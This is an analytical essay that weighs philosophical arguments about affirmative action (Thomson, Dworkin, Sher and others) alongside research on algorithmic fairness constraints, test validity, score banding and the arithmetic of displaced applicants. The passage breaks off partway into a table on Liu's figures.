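On this argument, Alex doesn't have to show that he deserves the job more than Blake does. His complaint is that the employer held him to one cut-off and Blake to another. If the employer instead trained a single formula under a fairness constraint, Newton could still object that the employer chose it with the applicants' groups in mind.

Justice Blackmun gave the best-known defense of using race to reach a society where race no longer matters, in the *Bakke* case of 1978. Terry Eastland and William Bennett answered that counting people by race could never lead there. Their answer is partly a prediction, which could be wrong. A critic who wants to rule out racial preferences even if they work needs a principle that doesn't depend on results.

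The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alan Goldman with doing more than anyone else in the early debate to supply a basis for the best-qualified applicant's claim to a place. In *Justice and Reverse Discrimination* (1979), Goldman asked what rules rational, self-interested people would agree on if none of them had an advantage over the others. They would want their interests considered equally, and therefore an equal opportunity to succeed through useful work. They would also want competent people in important jobs, because everyone benefits. So they would agree to give each position to the most competent applicant, who would then have a right to it.

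Mulligan, in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, notes that people usually justify hiring the best-qualified applicant by saying either that the applicant deserves the job or that it is efficient. If efficiency were the only reason, an employer that passed over Alex would harm its own business, but he would have no grievance. Under Goldman's rule he does have a grievance, because the rule gives the best-qualified applicant a right to the job.

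However, Goldman allowed short-term exceptions to the rule if they would make opportunities fairer later. The rule exists to protect equal opportunity, and applying it strictly where opportunities are already unequal can compound the injustice. If discrimination gave members of B worse schooling, a temporary preference that improved their opportunities could override Alex's right. Demographic parity as a standing policy would be much harder to defend in this way, because it has no end date and sets each group's share of places by its share of applicants.

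### Jobs as a way to make amends

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Preferential Hiring* (1973) starts from the view that nobody has a right to a particular job. Applicants have a right to equal consideration, but a community that has wronged some of its members may give them priority for benefits, including jobs. Similarly, if a veteran and another applicant do equally well on a civil service test, most people accept that the job may go to the veteran without a coin toss, because the community owes veterans something. In her view, it also owes something to women and Black people because it shut them out of universities and workplaces for so long.

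Thomson conceded that few of the young white men who would be passed over for jobs had wronged anybody. She still thought it "not entirely inappropriate" that they should lose out, because they had benefited from the wrongs the community had done.

Robert Simon replied in 1974 that preferential hiring is a strange way to compensate for past wrongs. It helps people with good qualifications, who are probably the members of their group that those wrongs harmed least. The young applicants it turns away are probably the white men least responsible for those wrongs, while older men keep the posts they got when women could not compete for them. An unsuccessful applicant for a university chairmanship made a similar point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, proposing that universities review all posts, senior and junior, instead of treating the people they exclude as "necessary casualties".

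Mary Anne Warren argued in 1977 that a man who loses a job through preference has very likely gained from sexism at other times, and that the woman who gets it has very likely lost by it. This is only a partial answer, because she could say only that it was very likely. A particular man may have gained little from sexism and still lose a whole job.

Alex can use Simon's reply whether he comes from a rich family or a poor one. The community may owe B a debt, but nothing in the example shows why Alex should bear it rather than the 60 members of A who keep their places, since he differs from them only in having a slightly lower score.

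He can also point out that Thomson restricted her defence to equally qualified candidates, although she suggested that it could be extended. If the difference between his score and Blake's is too small to mean anything, they are equally qualified and her argument applies. If the difference is real, someone has to argue for the extension. The philosopher Michael Philips has described several preferential strategies that don't lead to hiring less qualified people, but using separate cut-offs to achieve parity does lead to selecting less qualified people, at least as the score measures qualifications.

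### Whether talent creates a claim

Simon's reply assumes that Alex loses something he had a claim to. Thomas Nagel doubted this. In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), he argued that justice doesn't require preferential treatment, but that such treatment isn't seriously unjust either, because the system it departs from is already unjust.

Nagel described how a society might first abolish deliberate barriers against Black people and women, then realise that people can discriminate without meaning to and try to choose impartially. Even after that, some groups would still have worse chances, because society attaches very different rewards to different abilities. An employer has a good reason to hire an able person, who will do the work better. But ability is largely a matter of luck, and in Nagel's view it doesn't show that someone deserves the job's pay and status.

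If Nagel is right, Alex has missed out on something he wanted but had not earned. Blake had not earned it either, so the argument gives the employer no reason to prefer her. Nagel thought such a reason had to come from the social good that a preference might do.

Mulligan, in a book defending meritocracy, argues the opposite, that people deserve rewards strictly according to merit. But he adds that a just society must also have equal opportunity, so his theory fully supports Alex only if Alex and Blake had similar chances to develop their abilities. Nagel's argument weakens Goldman's theory less, because Goldman bases Alex's right on a rule that everyone would have agreed to, and Alex can have that right without deserving his talents.

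Ronald Dworkin denied that applicants have a right to any particular standard of selection. In "The DeFunis Case", a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, he defended a procedure much like separate cut-offs. The University of Washington's law school calculated a predicted average for each applicant from college grades and an aptitude test. It automatically rejected most applicants below a certain average but exempted members of some minorities. It turned down an applicant called DeFunis and conceded it would have admitted a minority applicant with the same average.

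Dworkin distinguished the right to equal treatment, meaning the same share of something (such as one vote each), from the right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same concern and respect as everyone else. In his example, a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would give the children equal chances but wouldn't show them equal concern.

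Since law schools can't give everyone a place, DeFunis had only the second right. Dworkin argued that the school respected it if the school took his loss seriously, had good reason to expect the community to gain more than people like him lost, and could not achieve roughly the same gain through a policy with a smaller burden. A school that funded scholarships by charging double fees to a few students picked by lot would fail the last condition, because it could spread the cost among everyone able to pay.

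In Dworkin's view, law schools choose clever applicants because clever lawyers are useful, not to reward them for being clever, so other useful qualities may count too. Washington's law school also gave preference to veterans who had left the school to go to war, and DeFunis did not object to that.

In "Why Bakke Has No Case" (The New York Review of Books, 1977), Dworkin applied the same reasoning to Allan Bakke, a white man rejected by a Californian medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities. He wrote that quick hands are a merit in a surgeon only because they help patients, and that if being Black helps a doctor do some medical work better, then that is a merit too. Two other schools had rejected Bakke because he was 33, and his age was as much beyond his control as his race. The Supreme Court ruled in Bakke's favour the following year.

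This reasoning seems to permit too much. In 1945, the University of Texas refused to admit a Black applicant named Sweatt to its law school, and it might have argued that firms had no use for Black lawyers. Dworkin replied that any benefit from excluding him depended on other people's contempt for Black people. He used the term "external preference" for a wish about what other people should get, and held that a policy that counts such wishes against people doesn't treat them as equals. The University of Washington could instead argue that a more equal society is more just, whatever people want.

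Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that arguments for charity also depend on wishes about what other people should have. He preferred a plain rule against all racial discrimination. He thought philosophers might safely follow Dworkin's reasoning, but he would rather courts did not try.

Under Dworkin's argument, Alex has no right to the place, but he can question the employer's purpose. A hospital short of doctors whom local patients trust would have a good answer, while a shop whose customers dislike members of A would not. Alex can also ask whether a smaller preference would do nearly as much good. Equal opportunity would select 75 people from A, including him, so the employer would have to explain what it gains by going further, to parity.

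### Restoring a lost ability to compete

George Sher's 1975 defence of preference is narrower than Thomson's. He agreed with Simon that a job is a poor way to make up for past suffering in general, but argued that discrimination can also leave a person less able to compete now, so they will keep losing out on jobs. A preference can restore the chance that person would have had. This also helps to explain why Alex should bear the burden when others don't, since without the preference he would benefit from Blake's handicap.

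Suppose the employer's score runs from 0 to 100, and Alex has 70 and Blake 64. Both scores are accurate. If discrimination at school lowered Blake's ability by ten points, she would have scored 74 without it and beaten Alex. Sher's argument then supports giving her the place, even though Alex would do the job better today. If discrimination lowered her ability by only three points, she would have scored 67 without it and still lost, so she has no claim to his place under Sher's argument.

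James Rachels argued similarly in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they did not face the obstacles their Black competitors did. He admitted that preferences might treat some white people unjustly, but thought that having no preferences would be unjust to Black people. Sher's version requires more of the employer, who has to know what happened to Blake and not only that she belongs to B.

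### When an algorithm does the selecting

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a man in much the same position as Alex. After an employer finds that its model favours men and corrects it, the man misses out on an interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Computer scientists usually call this a conflict between fairness to groups, such as demographic parity, and fairness to individuals, such as Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should receive similar treatment.

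Binns argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, because somebody has to decide which people count as similar. His example is a college that believes one group faces obstacles worth 100 points on an admissions test. The college can treat a score of 1,500 from that group as similar to 1,600 from the other, and so build the adjustment into its measure of individual fairness. If it believes the gap comes from people's own choices, it can compare raw scores. It could also use a group measure called equal calibration, under which a given score means the same chance of success in both groups.

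| What the employer believes about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from people's choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust conditions | Compare scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Binns argues that the important disagreement is between the two rows, not the two columns. To complain of unfairness, an applicant with a better raw score must dispute the employer's belief about what caused the gap.

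Alex may well dispute it. If the employer is sincere but wrong about what caused the gap, Alex would still lose his place, so the employer needs evidence as well as consistency. Alex could also accept that B's schools were unjustly bad but deny that this employer should make up for it by turning him away. Binns acknowledges that people disagree about how far a decision-maker should correct inequalities that arose elsewhere. His argument therefore shows that "individual" and "group" are poor names for the two sides, but it leaves much of the moral dispute unresolved.

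It does weaken one popular complaint, that the employer should have judged Alex as an individual. German lawyers call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. No scoring model achieves it. Alex has a high score because earlier recruits with similar records did well, so he has already gained from a generalisation. Dworkin made the same point about the medical school that rejected Bakke, which refused to interview anyone whose grades fell below a set average, although some of them would have made better doctors than some it interviewed.

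A human panel can favour a group without anyone knowing by how much. The University of Michigan's law school used no points for race, but its admissions director often consulted daily reports on the racial make-up of the incoming class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results were similar to those of the undergraduate college's points system. By contrast, an employer that uses separate cut-offs for each group has a list showing Alex in 70th place and can tell him exactly why he was turned away.

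This answers part of Newton's practical worry, because the employer can state the size of the preference and set a date for ending it. It doesn't answer her main objection, and it gives Alex the proof he needs to raise that objection himself. It also strengthens Simon's objection, because the member of A who loses out can now be identified.

Dworkin's defence gains the most, because his test requires the employer to take each loss seriously and look for a less burdensome policy, and both are easier when it can count the losses under every rule. He also valued openness. Justice Douglas had suggested that law schools could get similar results by grading minority applicants' tests differently, arguing that the tests measured their ability poorly. Dworkin called this "devious" if a school did it deliberately to reach the same result, and he preferred Washington's candour. By that standard, separate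 cut-offs that the employer discloses are better than a constraint hidden in a model's training, which may leave no list of who lost a place.

The number of people displaced can be exact without being justified. Parity displaces 20 people because B makes up 40% of the applicants, and nobody calculated the 20 by measuring an injury.

A single correction for everyone in a group ignores differences in their histories. Suppose again that discrimination lowered the scores of members of B, by ten points on average. Blake, a member of B who scored 64, went to excellent schools and lost no points. Bryn, another member of B, scored 55 after losing 20 points to discrimination. Bryn, Blake and Alex are competing for the last place.

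| | Actual score | With ten points for every member of B | With each person's own loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Blake | 64 | **74** | 64 |
| Bryn | 55 | 65 | **75** |

Alex loses the place under either correction. The individual correction gives it to someone who would have beaten him in a fair competition, as Sher's argument requires. The uniform correction gives it to someone who had no handicap, and Bryn still gets nothing. Sher himself saw that giving everyone in a group the same preference is too crude if the purpose is to make each competition fair. Carl Cohen, in *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, turns this into an argument against racial preferences in general, on the grounds that people are owed compensation for an injury, not for their skin colour.

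Human selectors have the same problem. Christopher Edley, who ran President Clinton's review of affirmative action in the 1990s, recalled that his colleagues kept returning to a hypothetical case in which a college has to choose between the white child of an Appalachian coal miner and the Black child of a successful neurosurgeon. An admissions officer who reads both files can at least notice the difference in their circumstances, whereas a group cut-off cannot account for it and so produces the same mistake in every such case.

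An employer could adjust for more than group membership. Binns gives the example of two people with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language and so may be more able. A model could make many such adjustments if the employer had the data, which would bring selection closer to what Sher wanted. But these adjustments might also defeat a racial aim, such as admitting more Black applicants. Dworkin noted that if a medical school reserved places for poor applicants and filled them by test score, almost none of those places would go to Black applicants.

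Dworkin didn't need a finer correction, because he defended preferences for what they would do for society and never claimed that the people who gained places were owed them. On his view, if hiring Blake serves a legitimate aim, it doesn't matter that she had an easy childhood or that Alex had a hard one. Many people will find that conclusion hard to accept, but it follows from the claim that selection isn't a reward.

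### Which arguments need an accurate score

So far the scores have been accurate, and Alex would do the job better than Blake. Suppose instead that the model underrates Blake, who would do the job at least as well as Alex.

| Argument | If Alex really is better | If the model underrates Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | Separate cut-offs wrong him | They still do, and the employer should find a better test for everyone |
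| Goldman | He has a right to the place, with exceptions | He has no such right if Blake is better |
| Thomson | Her argument covers him only if someone extends it | If the two are equal, the employer may choose Blake |
| Simon | He pays for a wrong he didn't commit | He may lose only an advantage that the error gave him |
| Nagel | His ability doesn't make him deserve the rewards | The same |
| Dworkin | He has no right to the place, but the employer gives up some performance | He has no right to it, and the employer gives up nothing |
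| Sher | Blake has a claim if discrimination caused the difference | She needs a corrected score and not compensation |

Newton, Nagel and Dworkin can therefore keep their main conclusions whatever the evidence shows about a particular model. Goldman can't, because his rule protects the most competent applicant, who may not be the one with the highest score. Sher's argument, unlike most defences of preference, depends on an accurate score, because if Blake is as able as Alex and the model has missed it, she has not lost the ability to compete.

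A model's predictions can also be accurate because they reflect unfair treatment. Binns observes that students may be less likely to succeed at a college because of racism or sexism within it. Similarly, Blake might be less likely than Alex to do well in the job because supervisors give members of B less help. The score would then accurately predict how each of them would do, but it wouldn't show that Alex is more competent, so even Goldman's rule would not give him the place.

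## Whether the score shows who is qualified

Suppose an employer's cut-off is 80 and its score understates the ability of everyone in group B by five points. An applicant from B who scores 77 should have scored 82, but loses the last place to an applicant from A who scores 80. If the employer adds five points to B's scores, the applicant from B gets the place. The applicant from A can truthfully complain of losing to someone with a lower original score, but that person is more able.

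The size of the correction matters too. If the employer adds ten points, an applicant from B who scores 71 but should have scored 76 also overtakes the applicant from A. If the original scores were accurate, any addition favours less able people. A constraint such as demographic parity fixes each group's share of the places without measuring the error in the score, so it makes the right correction only when those shares happen to match the ones accurate scores would produce.

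### Two assumptions about measurement

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates what a decision-maker wants to know from what it can record. An employer wants to know how well applicants understand the job, but may have only their years of experience. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so every method for making decisions fair relies on an assumption about how such qualities relate to the recorded data.

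One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that, apart from small errors, differences in the records match real differences between people. If so, a rule that treats people with similar records alike also treats people of similar ability alike. The other assumption is "we're all equal", which means that ability has nearly the same distribution in every group. Any large gap between groups' records must then come from how people were measured. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this second assumption, equalising the groups' results prevents discrimination, which they define as distorting the differences between groups more than the differences within them on the path from real ability to decision.

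They also regard equalising results between groups that really differ as discrimination against the better-performing group, because its members receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. This is the complaint of reverse discrimination, and in their framework it is correct whenever the assumption that "we're all equal" is false.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral choice to disregard a real difference in achievement because it comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, as in Binns's college example. This may be a good reason to displace someone, but it doesn't make that person any less prepared. Both assumptions can also be partly wrong. Groups may really differ, but by less than their records indicate, and the right correction is then smaller than the whole gap.

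The records a model learns from can be wrong. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from arrests. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the model will overstate that group's risk. Computer scientists call this label bias, meaning error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. It is hard to detect because the true rate of reoffending usually can't be measured.

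### When a constraint finds the better rule

Suppose that in the records of 1,000 past recruits, split between A and B as in the earlier example, supervisors rated 240 of the 600 from A as good workers (40%) and 80 of the 400 from B (20%). If the supervisors marked half of B's good workers as failures, B really had 160 good workers, or 40%, the same as A.

Suppose too that the best possible hiring rule misjudges 10% of the people in each group. It accepts 225 people from A and 150 from B. Of those 150, 90% are good workers, but the records show only 45% as good. A training procedure that only minimises errors on the records will therefore reject everyone in B.

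| Rule | Errors according to the records | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for A, reject everyone in B | 140 | 220 |
| Best rule for both groups | 155 | 100 |
| Reject everyone | 320 | 400 |

Equal opportunity rules out the first row, which accepts 84% of A's recorded successes and none of B's. The best rule passes because it accepts 84% of the recorded successes in each group. The supervisors' mistakes fell at random among B's good workers, so they reduced B's recorded successes without changing the share the rule accepts. Rejecting everyone also passes, but it produces far more errors. The constraint makes the model look worse when judged against the records, but cuts the model's real errors by more than half.

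Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this works in general, given enough data, under three conditions:

1. A's records are accurate. B's may omit some people or mark successes as failures, but the omissions and mistakes must be random among B's successes, and any omissions random among its failures.
2. The best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, at random. The groups therefore have the same true success rate.
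3. B is not too large a part of the data, and success is not too hard to predict.

The third condition consists of two inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is B's share of the population and η is the best rule's error rate. β₊ and β₋ are the shares of B's successes and failures that remain in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining successes that somebody has marked as failures. In the example, r is 0.4, nobody is missing and ν is 0.5, so both inequalities hold as long as η is below 37.5%. If B is no more than a quarter of the population, they hold for any error rate below a third, however severe the bias.

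An alternative is to give B's recorded successes more weight in training until both groups appear equally successful. Blum and Stangl show that this works against either kind of bias alone but can fail against both together. If half of B's good workers are marked as failures and enough of its real failures are missing from the data, the two errors cancel, so B's recorded success rate is correct and the reweighting changes nothing.

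They also concluded that demographic parity was inadequate. In their counterexample, half of B's successes are missing from the data. The best rule then accepts only a third of the remaining members of B but half of A, so it breaks parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which parity does find the best rule. The supervisor example meets them, because mislabelling people, unlike leaving them out, doesn't change who is in each group.

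Sharma and Deshpande also proved that, in the original setting, the two inequalities for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to cases where some people are harder to predict than others, and to any population if the model may decline to judge uncertain cases. But recovery eventually fails if the same bias recurs and each round also loses some of B's failures. An employer could face this problem if it trains each model on the recruits selected by the last one. They add that such simple models of bias can't fully represent how it enters real data.

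The second condition matters most to a displaced applicant. If B's true success rate is 40% and, as before, 90% of those selected do well, an employer with 100 places that imposes equal opportunity on the mislabelled records will take 60 people from A and 40 from B. Without the constraint, the model would reject everyone in B and all 100 places would go to A. The 40 people whom the constraint displaces are no more capable than their replacements. If B's true rate is 20%, the supervisors' ratings would look the same, but the theorem does not apply, and the same 60 and 40 split would pass over more promising people.

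### Reserving a place on the shortlist

Biased ratings can also distort shortlists that people draw up. Since 2002 the Rooney Rule has required teams in America's National Football League to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach, and many companies have copied it. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) calculated when such a rule improves the shortlist's quality.

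In their model, a committee picks finalists from a large pool that contains α minority candidates for every majority candidate. It judges majority candidates correctly but divides every minority candidate's potential by a number β greater than 1. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, with a few people far above the rest: the chance that someone's potential exceeds t is 1/t^(1+δ). If the committee picks only majority candidates, the rule replaces the weakest of them with the best minority candidate. With two finalists, this raises expected quality if φ is greater than 1, where

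φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−q) × (1 + q/(1 + c))] / [q(1 + c)^(−1−q)]

with q = δ/(1 + δ) and c = α/β^(1+δ). In words, φ is the expected potential of the best minority candidate divided by that of the second-best majority candidate, counting only the cases in which the committee would have picked two majority candidates.

Under the formula, the rule raises expected quality only if the committee's bias is large. When δ is 1 and the groups are the same size, β must be above about 1.85, so the committee must see little more than half of a minority candidate's potential. With half as many minority candidates as majority ones, β must be above about 2.9. With a quarter as many, the rule doesn't raise expected quality however biased the committee is, because the best of a small group is seldom as good as the second-best of a large one. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule improves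 a shortlist of a given length, it also improves a longer one.

The rule reserves an interview, not a job, so a mistake does less harm than it would in hiring. The calculation, like Blum and Stangl's, assumes that the groups have equal potential. Both results show that a constraint can improve a selection, but they cannot establish that a particular employer's ratings are biased.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

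The best-documented case of such bias is the hospital algorithm that Kim uses as an example of a badly chosen target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for an extra-care programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

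The algorithm did not use race. It was built to predict medical costs, and Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the next year. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. Because the score predicted spending, it understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients.

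To estimate the effect of a correction, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an upper estimate of what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a hospital has to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

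The white patients who would lose their places under the second model were, on the whole, less ill than the people who would replace them. In another simulation, which used the programme's actual number of places, patients chosen by predicted cost accounted for 4.7% of all active chronic conditions, and those chosen by predicted illness accounted for 7.6%. A hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would still prefer to choose by predicted cost, because those patients accounted for 10% of all costs, compared with 6.7% for those chosen by predicted illness. Who is "better qualified" therefore depends on the programme's purpose, and the purpose of a health programme is obviously to help people who are ill.

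An employer can make the same mistake if it wants good workers but trains its model on pay, promotions or supervisors' ratings. However, the researchers could prove the bias only because patients' blood tests gave them a separate measure of what the hospital cared about. Most employers have no equally good measure of job performance.

### How well employment tests predict

Psychologists have studied conventional tests for much longer. They measure a test's validity by the correlation between scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For two decades many relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that such figures were considerably too high.

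The error came from a correction for applicants who weren't hired. An employer can usually compare scores with performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, their scores vary little and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had mostly chosen in other ways. In those studies, leaving out the other applicants had little effect on the correlation, and researchers had adjusted it as if the effect were large.

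The table gives some results from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column is the average white score minus the average Black score, in standard deviations.

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
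| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

A later estimate puts the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at only 0.23. Some psychologists think the revision goes too far because it leaves many studies unadjusted.

These figures weaken a displaced applicant's claim to have been the better candidate. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, an applicant who scores a full standard deviation above another would do the job better 66% of the time with a validity of 0.51, 59% with 0.31, and 57% with 0.23. A displaced applicant who outscored the person selected by only a few points is still more likely to be the better performer, but the probability is only slightly above 50%.

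Employers rarely rely on one test, though. Sackett and colleagues found that average validity across combinations of five common methods fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. Using structured interviews might also narrow the gap without any fairness constraint. In the table, they now appear to predict performance better than cognitive tests do, with less than a third of the gap. The review doesn't cover the accuracy of newer methods such as machine-scored video interviews.

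### Whether tests understate minority candidates

A test can predict poorly without being biased against anyone. Psychologists usually look for bias by fitting a single line that predicts everyone's performance from their scores, then checking whether each group performs better or worse than the line predicts. If members of B perform better, the test under-predicts their performance, and a correction in their favour improves the selection. If they perform worse, the test over-predicts their performance.

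Most findings suggest that tests do not understate how well Black candidates will perform. The National Academies committee that reviewed the General Aptitude Test Battery in 1989 found that a single prediction line for Black and white workers was more likely to over-predict Black workers' performance than to under-predict it. Among the carpenters in its data, for example, Black workers who passed did poor work more often than white workers who passed. Studies of American college admission tests have generally found that they over-predict Black students' grades too, though they tend to under-predict women's. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, argued that valid and unbiased selection procedures often guarantee unequal selection rates, and will continue to as long as large racial differences in job-related skills remain.

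This is good evidence against assuming that a low score hides high ability. It isn't conclusive, because the check depends on the performance records being correct. In the example above, where supervisors marked half of B's good workers as failures, even a perfect test of ability would seem to over-predict for B. Individual questions can also work differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found this among Black test-takers on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test.

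Over-prediction on a conventional test also doesn't justify using a model like the hospital's. The hospital's score failed because it predicted the wrong outcome, and an employer has to check whether its own model makes the same mistake.

### Scores too close to separate

A score can be right on average for two groups and still have more random error for one of them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) identifies this difference as a source of discrimination separate from bias. It often occurs when a model is trained on few members of a group.

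One response is banding, which treats scores within a range as equal. Suppose a score typically misses a person's true level by three points (its standard error). The difference between two people's scores then has a standard error of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. By the usual 95% standard, two scores must differ by about 8.3 points before an employer can be confident that the higher one reflects greater ability. The employer could therefore put everyone who scored from 84 to 92 in one band and choose among them on other grounds.

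In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, white firefighters challenged promotions under an affirmative-action plan. The city had banded its exam scores, so a Black candidate who scored 92 could be treated as tied with a white candidate who scored 93. One plaintiff argued that this broke the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race. Posner (2001), writing for the Seventh Circuit, rejected the claim. He compared banding to a school's switch from number marks to letter grades, which removes "meaningless gradations" and is unlikely to favour one group. The switch helps a student with 90, who gets the same A as one with 100, but hurts a student with 89.

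He added that banding would be illegal if an employer adopted it to make lower Black scores seem higher, so the same bands can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the employer drew them. Timing also matters, since the Supreme Court later said in *Ricci* that New Haven could not have introduced bands after seeing the results by race.

Score bands still have cutoffs, which an employer has to justify. In 1995, Chicago gave another exam to fire department applicants. The city rated those who scored 89 or more highly qualified, and told those who scored between 65 and 88 that they were qualified but unlikely to be hired (Easterbrook, 2011). In *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the way the city hired from this exam violated Title VII.

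Displaced applicants can fairly object to wide bands, because failing to prove that two people differ does not show that they are equal. If the standard error is three points and nothing else is known about two applicants, the one who scores four points higher has about an 83% chance of being the abler, yet a band treats them as tied. In *Furlong*, the employer went as far as treating 127 candidates as equal.

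*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) proposes a more flexible method called partial ordering. It gives each applicant a range instead of a single score, and ranks one person above another only if their ranges don't overlap. In one example, Trisha's range is 92 to 95, Adam's is 85 to 87 and Max's is 80 to 90. Max is nonbinary, and has a wide range because the training data contained few nonbinary people. Trisha ranks above Adam and Max, but the method doesn't rank either of them above the other.

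The employer first uses past hiring data to estimate how large the errors are and whether they differ between groups. It then builds the ranges, selects people whom no other applicant clearly beats, and chooses at random where the ranking leaves a tie. In another example, three applicants score 82, 68 and 67 on a test that is accurate to within three points, and the employer can interview two of them. The applicant with 82 gets an interview, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second. Ordinary ranking would reject the applicant with 67 every time.

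Partial ordering handles random error better than consistent understatement. In the example that opened this section, a range of three points either way would give the applicant from B 74 to 80 and the applicant from A 77 to 83. Because the ranges overlap, the applicant from B, who is the better candidate, would get an even chance instead of certain rejection. Correcting the five-point error first would help more.

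The method doesn't aim at any particular share for each group, and it can make a selection more or less proportional. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the width of the ranges affects the quality of the selection, and that two reasonable ways of calculating them can select different people. They also worry that cautious employers may avoid applicants with wide ranges. The method is legally weakest when the range depends on a person's race or sex, since two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions. Salem and colleagues defend such ranges by relying on *Johnson* and on valid affirmative-action plans, both of which offer less protection than they did in 2022.

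### What would show that a score is biased

The most direct test compares how well people from different groups with the same score do the job. If 75% of A's recruits who scored between 80 and 84 do the job well, and 85% of B's do, the score understates the ability of B's recruits. If the two figures are equal, it doesn't, and adding points for B would displace more promising people.

Testing whether a score shows who is qualified requires a measure of performance that doesn't share the score's suspected bias. The hospital algorithm would have looked unbiased if it had been checked against costs, and a model that had learned supervisors' prejudices could look unbiased if it were checked against their ratings. Marks from people who don't know whose work they are marking would be better evidence.

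A comparison of the groups' success rates should cover recruits near the cut-off, not everyone selected. Group A may have more people with very high scores, which would raise its average success rate and hide that its recruits near the cut-off do worse than group B's. The dispute is about these marginal recruits because a fairness constraint changes decisions about them first.

The employer also needs results for people below the cut-off, whom it would normally never hire. Salem and colleagues point out that nobody ever learns the true ability of such applicants. An employer could learn something about it by filling a few places at random with applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, then comparing how members of each group perform. It would give up only a little by doing so, since these applicants are almost as promising as the people they replace.

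Finally, it needs enough people. If an employer hires 20 members of B and 18 do well, the true success rate for recruits like them could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. One such round of hiring is too small to reveal a gap of ten percentage points between groups. A large employer could pool several years of results, and smaller employers with similar jobs could share a vendor's data. A rejected applicant usually has none of this information, and an employer in a dispute over a single round of hiring may not have enough.

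## Who loses places, and how many

Even when a score ranks people correctly, most of those rejected under a fairness constraint would have been rejected without it. In the 1,000-person example, the employer rejects 540 members of group A under demographic parity, but only 20 of them (3.7%) lose a place because of the constraint.

### The arithmetic of selective admission

Liu (2002), in *The Causation Fallacy*, applied this kind of arithmetic to affirmative action at American universities. Racial preferences gave minority applicants a much better chance of getting into selective universities. Liu used the term "causation fallacy" for the common inference that they must therefore have given white applicants a much worse chance. The inference fails when applicants greatly outnumber places and few of them belong to a minority, because the places that greatly raise a small group's chance of admission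 may lower a large group's chance only slightly.

His main example is Allan Bakke's case against the medical school at Davis, California. In 1974, 3,109 people applied through the ordinary route for the 84 places not reserved for minorities, so their average chance of admission was 2.7%. If they had competed for all 100 places and won every one, their average chance would have been 3.2%. Bakke was a stronger applicant than most and got an interview, as about one in six did. Among those interviewed, the reserved places lowered the average chance from 19.2% to 16.2%.

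Liu made similar comparisons for applicants to five selective colleges and for white applicants to the University of Michigan whose marks resembled those of Jennifer Gratz, the plaintiff in *Gratz v. Bollinger*. He assumed that without racial preferences these institutions would have admitted as many applicants with similar marks as they did, but at the same rate for every race. Except in the last row, the first two columns of figures are his. The other two follow from them.

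| Applicants | Chance with the preference | Chance without it | Displaced, as a share of those rejected | Displaced, as a share of those who would have got in |
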